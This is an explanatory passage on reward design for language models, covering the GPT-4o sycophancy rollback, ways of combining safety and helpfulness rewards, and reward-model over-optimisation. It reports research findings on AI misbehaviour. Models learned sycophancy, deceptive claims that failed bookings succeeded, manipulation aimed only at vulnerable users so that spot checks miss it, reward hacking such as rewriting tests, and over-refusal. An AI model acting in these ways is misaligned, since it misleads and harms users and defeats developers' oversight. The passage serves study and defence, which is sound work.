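OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

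A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the ratings reward, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the ratings reward a weight of $w$, flattery wins when

$$0.4 + 0.9w > 1.0 + 0.2w$$

which happens once $w$ passes 0.86. Halving the weight on the primary reward halves this threshold to 0.43. The table shows how often the best generator would choose flattery if the two answers were equally likely before training and beta, the strength of the KL penalty, were 0.1.

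| Primary weight | Ratings weight | Frank answer's total | Flattering answer's total | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 62% |

Either change alone leaves flattery rare, but together they make it the usual answer. Testing each change separately would miss this.

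OpenAI's offline tests of the combined update generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. But those tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, so they shared a weakness with the reward. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

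Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users in A/B tests were more likely to come back daily to a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking.

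Complaints and internal monitoring had made the problem clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from March, was among the versions that chief executive Sam Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to it partly to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

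### What OpenAI changed

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In its fuller account, the company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

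OpenAI still called thumbs ratings from users often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries quoted a spokesperson who said that OpenAI also monitors how many people come back, as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, but they wouldn't have revealed this failure, because HH did well on them too.

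Some users wanted the warmer behaviour back. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some people complained that it was cold. OpenAI later let users choose among several personalities. Only about 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o daily when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, but Fortune (2026) reports that some protested, partly because they found its successor's personality cold.

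### Training for approval can target vulnerable users

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training for approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as a wish to return to drug use. As a booking assistant, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because the simulated users couldn't see the error.

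In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Targeting these users earns more reward than treating everyone alike, and it is hard to detect because a random check of 50 conversations would include none of them 36% of the time.

The defences that Williams and colleagues tried often failed. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved scores on standard safety tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false claims, but the model started discouraging users from booking at all. The harmful models often showed little change on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

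Williams and colleagues saw the same general pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the users were simulated, and the background descriptions of the vulnerable users hinted that they were gullible. The researchers report that the targeting didn't depend on those particular hints. They did not repeat the experiment on real people, which would have raised ethical problems.

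Ratings from real users show a similar but less dramatic pattern. Sharma and colleagues looked for Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs or replace their own judgment, for example by confirming a persecution fantasy or scripting every message to a partner. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million ordinary conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

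This doesn't prove that the harmful parts caused the approval, because each rating covered a whole conversation and users chose whether to give one. But some users who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Ratings given before they felt this regret can't reflect it. A later section considers users whose values the system may have changed.

### Why user feedback is still worth having

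User feedback can reveal harms that tests miss. OpenAI's tests missed the GPT-4o failure, which user ratings had helped cause, but user complaints helped expose it within days. The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Annotators working through a prepared list of prompts could not have revealed this change in use.

Users are also more varied than annotators. PKU-SafeRLHF relied on 28 annotators following one set of guidelines. Peng and colleagues compared datasets of equal size and found that those with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models. But they used general tests, so more users may not mean better ethical judgments. Filtering can also undo the benefit by excluding users, as it did with every WildChat user who wrote in a language other than English or Chinese.

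Complaints are often more useful as warnings than as a reward signal. One detailed report that a chatbot insulted someone's religion can lead a developer to write a new test or correct a rule, even if a thousand other users liked the answer. The same report would barely change the answer's average rating.

### Defending against dishonest ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a few hundred dishonest ratings can shift a model's behaviour, and that diluting them with honest ratings is a weak defence. Developers therefore need safeguards even when most users are honest.

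Developers can limit the effect of coordinated rating campaigns by capping the number of ratings they count from each account. If 20 accounts submit 30 ratings each, a cap of three reduces their total from 600 to 60. A campaign with hundreds of accounts could get round this, so developers can also look for sudden bursts of similar ratings on one subject. Training only on ratings requested from randomly chosen users would make it harder for organisers to decide which answers their supporters rate.

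Developers can also limit what ratings can change. Han and colleagues suggest using the love-reaction reward only for answers that already score highly on helpfulness. A similar condition on safety would stop popularity from making up for a violation, as long as the safety score is accurate. Before release, developers can train one version with the latest ratings and one without, then examine the subjects on which their answers differ.

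Automatic filters shouldn't discard every burst of similar ratings, because genuine outrage can also cause one. Many users complained about GPT-4o at once in April 2025, and they were right. It would be safer to keep such a burst out of training until someone has read the conversations behind it.

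## Combining ethical and helpfulness signals

Training needs a single score for each output, but developers who want a model to be both useful and acceptable usually have at least two, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The rule for combining them matters most in borderline cases, where the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one.

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. A full answer gives working instructions, a partial answer describes common methods in general terms, and a refusal gives no information. The table shows illustrative scores for each response and its reward under three rules.

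| | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Harm | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety factor (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, harm weight 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Weighted sum, harm weight 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Veto on any harm | −10 | 5 | 1 |
| Helpfulness × safety factor | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A fourth rule, a constraint, doesn't fit in the table because it depends on the generator's average behaviour.

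### Weighted sums

Like the graded penalty for detectors, a weighted sum subtracts harm $c$, multiplied by a weight $w$, from helpfulness $h$:

$$r = h - w\,c$$

The full answer has 3 more points of helpfulness than the partial one and 2 more points of harm, so the partial answer scores higher only if $w$, the weight on harm, exceeds 1.5. However large the weight, a harmful answer can still score higher if it is helpful enough. Developers can choose the weight by hand or fit it to ranked examples, as in rule-based rewards.

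Users will still sometimes see the other answers when the partial answer's reward is only slightly higher. If all three answers were equally likely before training and beta, the strength of the KL penalty, is 1, the best generator gives the full answer 27% of the time at a weight of 2 and 0.7% of the time at a weight of 4.

Very high weights cause over-refusal because harm scores contain errors. If a grader wrongly gives the partial answer a harm score of 0.5, the refusal scores higher once the weight exceeds 8.

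*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a related problem in a model that can ask clarifying questions before answering a risky request. The reward adds points for safety, helpfulness and short conversations, and subtracts them for over-refusal. When safety and over-refusal had similar weights, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The final reward gives safety a much larger weight.

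### Vetoes

A veto gives every violation the same low score, however helpful the answer is:

$$r = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } c \le \tau \\ -K & \text{if } c > \tau \end{cases}$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 0 and a penalty $K$ of 10, the full answer gets −10, so the partial answer gets the higher reward. The caps in Qwen3Guard's hybrid reward work similarly. *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains web-search agents, also gives unsafe answers a negative score and counts helpfulness only for safe ones.

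A harsher veto makes the generator more sensitive to false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly flags the partial answer with probability $f$ and never flags the refusal. The partial answer's average reward is then $5(1-f) - 10f$, which falls below the refusal's reward once $f$ exceeds 27%. If the penalty is 100 instead of 10, this threshold drops to 3.8%.

*ProMedical* (2026) introduces a medical reward model with a safety veto, meant to stop usefulness from overriding ethical constraints. False alarms are a practical concern with such a veto. The model scored 77% on a test of veto accuracy, about the same as GPT-5, while most existing open models scored below 70%.

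A veto also applies the same penalty regardless of severity. Harm scores of 2 and 200 both result in a reward of −10, so if all the generator's attempts at a prompt break the rule, the reward doesn't steer it towards the least harmful one.

Developers can apply a similar rule to the training data for direct preference optimisation. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which reverses any preference pair in which people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the car example, the partial answer would still beat the refusal, but the full answer would lose to both.

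### Constraints and Safe RLHF

Under a constraint, the developer sets a budget for average harm and trains the generator to be as helpful as possible within it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to language models. They trained a reward model $R$ on helpfulness comparisons and a cost model $C$ on harm comparisons and safety labels, then set the generator this problem:

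$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b$$

Here $b$ is the budget. The original goal was for every output to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible output, so the constraint limits the average cost instead.

In practice, the generator trains on $R - \lambda C$, which is a weighted sum with a weight that changes during training. The weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier, rises when the average cost $\bar C$ is over budget and falls when it is under:

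$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar C_k - b)$$

This example uses a budget of 0.5, a starting multiplier of 1 and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.04, the value Dai and colleagues used in two of their three training rounds. If the generator always gives the full answer, the average cost is 2, which is 1.5 over budget. The logarithm of the multiplier rises by $0.04 \times 1 \times 1.5 = 0.06$, so the multiplier becomes 1.06. The full answer is now worth $8 - 1.06 \times 2 = 5.88$, still more than the partial answer's 5. If the generator kept giving full answers, the sixth update would raise the multiplier to 1.53 and make the partial answer worth more.

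The generator would then switch to partial answers, the average cost would drop below the budget, and the multiplier would start to fall. Ignoring the KL penalty, the generator and the multiplier balance when the generator gives the full answer 25% of the time, which uses exactly the full budget. A constraint with a positive budget therefore limits how often the generator gives the harmful answer but still allows it some of the time.

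Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labellers. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. These improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the researchers also collected new comparisons in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts from successful attacks on the model.

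Dai and colleagues compared a changing multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the results below those from the changing multiplier on both goals.

The cost model is a weak point of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, and six responses yield 15 comparisons but only six safety labels. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a safe response a positive cost because the alternatives were even safer. In one of its examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model rated this response unsafe.

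Pandit and colleagues trained a cost model on harmful-or-harmless labels alone, and human evaluators preferred the resulting generator in about 60% of comparisons. By contrast, Dai and colleagues had earlier found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined method did. The two teams used different data, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

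Safe RLHF is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs experiments with the Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge to the best solution, even when interactions have no fixed length. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the generator unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

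### Products and safe-completions

The product rule comes from OpenAI's work on safe-completions, which are answers that help as much as the safety rules allow. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the problem with training a model only to comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed specifications when asked a technical question about igniting a firework material from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information. Its training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent more than the danger of its own answer.

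The new reward multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 for an output that follows the rules, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and between 0 and 1 for a minor or borderline one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the output does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives.

Multiplying helpfulness by a safety factor penalizes harm more heavily in a more helpful answer. On the scale of the car example, lowering the safety factor from 1 to 0.9 takes 0.8 points from an answer with a helpfulness of 8, but only 0.1 from the refusal. The partial answer scores highest when the full answer's safety factor is below 0.625, so a small change in the grader's judgment near that point can reverse the result.

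The product also gives a severe violation and a safe but worthless reply the same reward of 0, so the generator has no incentive to prefer the safe reply. Giving credit for a well-explained refusal reduces this problem, because the generator then has a safe option that earns more than 0.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains the generator on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal with alternatives. A user who clearly states an intention to cause harm gets a refusal, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

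Yuan and colleagues compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe-completions. Outside reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The last column shows how often the reviewers found each model more helpful than its counterpart. The remaining comparisons were ties.

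| Model | Safe answers | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so the experimental pair is better evidence about the method.

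In automated tests of that pair, safe-completions improved safety on requests that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose. On clearly malicious requests, safety was about the same overall, with a small decline for illicit topics, but helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. That scale favours the new style of refusal because it gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and credits safety advice.

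None of these experiments isolates the effect of the product rule, because the supervised examples and the reward changed together. A veto or a weighted sum that used the same graders might have done just as well. Some researchers have improved refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, makes refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Scores on different scales

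The effect of a weight depends on the scales of the scores it combines. If helpfulness in the car example were scored from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the partial answer would score highest only with a harm weight above 15. A developer who kept the weight at 2 would get a generator that gave full answers.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several outputs for a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If developers first add together separate reward signals, such as those for ethics and helpfulness, the signal that varies most dominates the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the other signals can then have almost no effect on training.

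*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each signal separately before adding them. With weights $w_k$, output $i$ gets the combined score

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $r_{k,i}$ is its score on signal $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that signal's mean and standard deviation across the sampled outputs. With equal weights, the three answers about car theft get −0.25, 0.82 and −0.57, so the partial answer wins whether helpfulness runs to 10 or 100. The full method then rescales the totals across the whole batch.

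This fix can give a trivial lapse and a catastrophe the same score, which is a serious drawback for an ethical standard. If one of three answers is harmful and the other two are harmless, the harmful one gets a normalised safety score of −1.41 whether its harm is 0.02, 2 or 200. The method also gives no safety signal when every answer is equally harmful. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the original differences in total reward and changes only the divisor, so that a large-scale signal can't dominate it. This preserves severity, but the developer still has to put the signals on sensible scales.

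Adding a new signal can also weaken an existing one. Suppose helpfulness and safety vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, one point of safety adds $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, to the advantage. If the developer adds an independent user-ratings signal with a standard deviation of 3, one point of safety adds $1/\sqrt{11}$, or 0.30, even though its weight is unchanged. In the GPT-4o episode, a new ratings signal also helped weaken an older one, though OpenAI did not describe the exact mechanism.

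A constraint on average harm offers some protection when developers add a new signal, because the multiplier on harm rises if the signal pushes average harm over the limit. With any of the other rules, developers can keep a fixed set of borderline answers and check whether different answers score highest each time they add a signal.

### When the average hides severe cases

If 990 of 1,000 outputs have a cost of −1 and the other 10 have a cost of 50, the average cost is −0.49, so the generator meets a budget of zero despite ten severe violations.

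In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the term "safety compensation" for when very safe answers make up for unsafe ones in the average cost. One of their generators met the limit on average cost even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training on the average didn't make it safer. Their method replaces each answer's cost $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. The number of unsafe answers then fell during training.

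A different problem is that developers can only estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a margin for this uncertainty and test the trained generator on prompts they had set aside. It passes only if

$$\bar C + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \le b$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $n$ is the number of test outputs, and $t$ depends on the required confidence. Suppose the budget is 0, the average cost is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the developer wants 90% confidence. The upper bound is 0.44 with 100 outputs, which fails, and −0.10 with 4,000, which passes. If a generator fails, the algorithm reports "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the previous model.

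In one trial at each of five budgets, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest budgets, while the new method met all five. But the guarantee covers only the average cost assigned by the cost model, so it allows rare severe violations and any harm that the model misses. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts.

A developer can control the rare cases directly by looking at the worst outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst fraction of outcomes. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the average cost is 50 for the worst 1% and 9.2 for the worst 5%.

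In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole range of the generator's harm scores with that of the model before reinforcement learning. Their method, RAD, lets developers choose which part of the range counts most. They suggest that a medical system might need to avoid almost all harmful outputs, while a general assistant could be allowed more risk.

The experiments compared Safe RLHF with several versions of RAD on a 3-billion-parameter model. The cost model rated 93% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 97% for the RAD version that used CVaR and 92% for the version that weighted all costs equally. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time and more harmful 24.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. Focusing on the worst cases, as CVaR does, thus made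 answers slightly safer but, according to the reward model, less helpful.

No such measure can account for an output too rare to appear in the sample. If one output in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one.

### Absolute prohibitions and trade-offs

Some harms seem too serious to trade against helpfulness. A weighted sum implies that enough helpfulness to one user could justify instructions for a weapon that kills thousands of other people, who get none of the benefit. It also depends on accurate scores, and one overestimate of helpfulness could outweigh a grave violation. An absolute prohibition applies whatever the helpfulness score. It is also easier to explain to the public, and a user can't argue the system out of it by describing a good enough purpose.

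The main objection to absolute rules is that almost every useful answer carries some risk. A chemistry lesson could help a poisoner, and a rule against any contribution to harm would leave little besides refusals. A workable prohibition needs a threshold, and choosing the threshold means weighing benefits against harms in advance. Two nearly identical answers can then fall on opposite sides of the threshold and get very different rewards. Absolute rules can also conflict. A chatbot can't always keep a user's secrets and always warn someone the user plans to hurt.

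Pandit and colleagues call harmlessness "non-negotiable" but limit only the average cost, because they expect a limit on every output to make training brittle. The generator would have to respond to the single worst output, whose high cost may be only an error by the cost model.

These objections are weakest for prohibitions that are narrow, severe and easy to recognise, such as a ban on detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. Few legitimate users need such instructions, so false alarms do limited damage, and a missed violation could be disastrous. A veto suits these cases, along with an output filter to catch the rare violations that remain after training. Standards such as respectfulness or sensitivity to a user's distress are matters of degree, and graders often disagree about them, so a weighted sum or a product suits them better.

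## When the generator exploits errors in the reward model

The final score contains errors whichever rule combines the signals, and training the generator on that score amplifies them. The errors are worst on outputs unlike the reward model's training examples, which came from an earlier generator.

Suppose people preferred answers about grief that opened with a sentence of sympathy. Because no answer in its data had five such sentences in a row, the reward model may learn that more sympathy is always better. A generator trained on that score will eventually open its answers with five sentences of sympathy.

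Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate this failure from ordinary noise. If the score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent random error $Z$, and both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings on average

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points of true quality. If the error varies half as much as the quality does, two-thirds of any gain is real. Noise like this wastes effort, but it never makes the outputs worse as the score rises. For quality to fall, the link between score and quality has to break down on unfamiliar outputs, as it does with the five sentences of sympathy.

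### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far training can go before quality falls. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a generator against a small reward model and used the large one to measure the true quality of the generator's outputs.

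The small model's score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence from the starting generator. The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty) reflects how quickly the errors take over. The peak is where the slope, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, equals zero:

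$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, true quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True quality, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |

At a divergence of 148 the generator is no better than before training, and beyond that it is worse. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$. In this example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak to 3.09 and move it to a divergence of 106.

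Best-of-n selection followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from data with up to 1,000 outputs per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small reward model's top choice among ten answers was "A sponge". Its top choice among a hundred was a confused description of a tornado, which it scored much higher than "A sponge" and the large model scored much lower. Results for individual questions are noisy, though, and the curve appears only in averages over many questions.

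The experiment used the large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so the curve leaves out any error from the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for a bias towards long answers did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

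### When a more accurate judge trains a worse generator

The reward model that agrees best with held-out human judgments may not be the best one to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories, some reasoning before giving a verdict and others answering immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of stories written by people.

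The researchers then used the judges to train story generators, and a larger judge rated the results on an Elo scale. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the generator's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training. With an immediate judge of the same size, it peaked at 961. The immediate judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons.

This doesn't prove that reasoning is harmful. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the larger judge that rated the stories was an immediate one, which may have biased it towards stories from generators trained with immediate judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human stories clearly didn't predict how reliable it would be once a generator was training on it.

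### What generators exploit

In their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues trace these failures to compression. A reward model reduces many qualities, such as honesty, tone and safety, to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Training then pushes the generator toward whichever of those outputs is easiest to produce.

The survey sorts exploits by their target:

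| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features | Long, polite or flattering answers |
| Reasoning | An invented argument for a correct answer |
| The evaluator | Text that plays on a judge's known biases |
| The environment | Rewriting the tests or logs that determine the score |

Wang and colleagues expect generators to move down this list as they become more capable. Gao and colleagues had already warned that their curve might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which the systems they studied could not do.

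### Stopping earlier

The simplest remedy is to keep the generator closer to its starting point, with a stronger KL penalty or a shorter training run. Gao and colleagues found that the two had much the same effect. True quality depended on how far the generator had moved, with or without a penalty. A penalty can therefore stop the generator near its peak quality but can't raise that peak. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

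During real training, developers have no measure of true quality, so they can't see how it changes. They can ask people to rate outputs from several stages of training and stop when later outputs no longer get better ratings.

The right stopping point also depends on how much preference data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified model in which the true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality is at most

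$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the generator further can't raise this limit and gives it more room to exploit errors.

Because of the logarithm, a little more optimisation requires much more data. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which is just enough to turn a generator that gives the acceptable answer one time in ten into one that always gives it.

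Aouad and colleagues tested the idea with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true quality they could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, as predicted, and this relationship explained 95–99% of the variation. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted about as well. They selected and reweighted existing outputs instead of training a generator, so the rule is only a rough guide for training one.

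### Collecting fresh labels

A developer can also update the reward model. People judge outputs from the newly trained generator, and the developer retrains the reward model on those judgments, then trains the generator again.

If the generator covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate from the curve that true quality should rise by an extra $\beta d \log k$. At the peak in the earlier example, a second round would add 1.24, but a fourth would add only 0.52.

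Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter generator. In each round, a large reward model standing in for people compared new outputs for 1,000 prompts. After one round, true quality collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains from further rounds faded after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained whatever the researchers tried.

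Training each new reward model on the labels from every round worked better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the generator from its original version each time was safest. When the researchers continued from the latest generator instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its outputs had become less varied. These two choices mattered most, so developers should keep the original generator and all the old labels.

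This kind of retraining responds to changes in the generator, and people apply the same standard to outputs that nobody had judged before. Society's norms can also change, so an old output may need a new label. Pooling worked well for Wolf and colleagues because their simulated judge applied the same standard throughout. If people have come to see a once-ordinary word for disabled people as demeaning, a reward model trained on pooled labels will keep rewarding it. Later sections cover changes in norms.

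### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. The developer can take the average score or, more cautiously, the lowest. In this invented example, two of the three models overrate an exploit:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
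| Good answer | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The exploit ranks higher when the three scores are averaged, but the good answer ranks higher when only the lowest score counts. Neither rule would help if all three models made the same error. Using the lowest score also lets one overly strict model block a permitted answer, so a developer who applies this rule to an ethical standard should check for over-refusal.

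Wolf and colleagues built ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was no better than using the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round both methods nearly matched the results of pooling all the labels. They also tried averaging the models' parameters, which avoids running several models at once. In the experiments with the smaller models, this did about as well as the ordinary ensemble.

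### Searching for the reward model's failures

A developer can look for errors in the reward model before the generator exploits them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide this search.

To find good answers that the reward model underrates, the method starts with a generator trained on people's preferences. At each step, the generator proposes its most probable next words or word fragments, and the method picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should still be a good answer, because a well-behaved generator proposed every piece of it. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, the method uses another generator, trained on reversed preferences, and picks the pieces that raise the reward.

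Pathmanathan and Huang searched for variants of answers in the 5% of pairs about which the reward model was most confident. A variant counted as a failure if the reward model ranked it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair. They added the failures to the data with the correct labels and retrained the reward model.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The researchers then tested the new reward model on answers that another language model had altered by padding them, or by repeating harmful words, misspelling them or putting them in capitals. On average, the alterations reduced the new model's accuracy less than the original's, though the new model did slightly worse than the original with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered answers barely changed, falling from 63.3% to 62.7%, or three pairs out of 512.

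REFORM's main weakness is that no person checks the new labels. If the well-behaved generator already writes subtly condescending answers, REFORM will label them as good and train the reward model to score them highly. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the failures, which would be a sensible precaution for an ethical standard. They also acknowledge that no search can find every failure.

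### Reading the generator's hidden states

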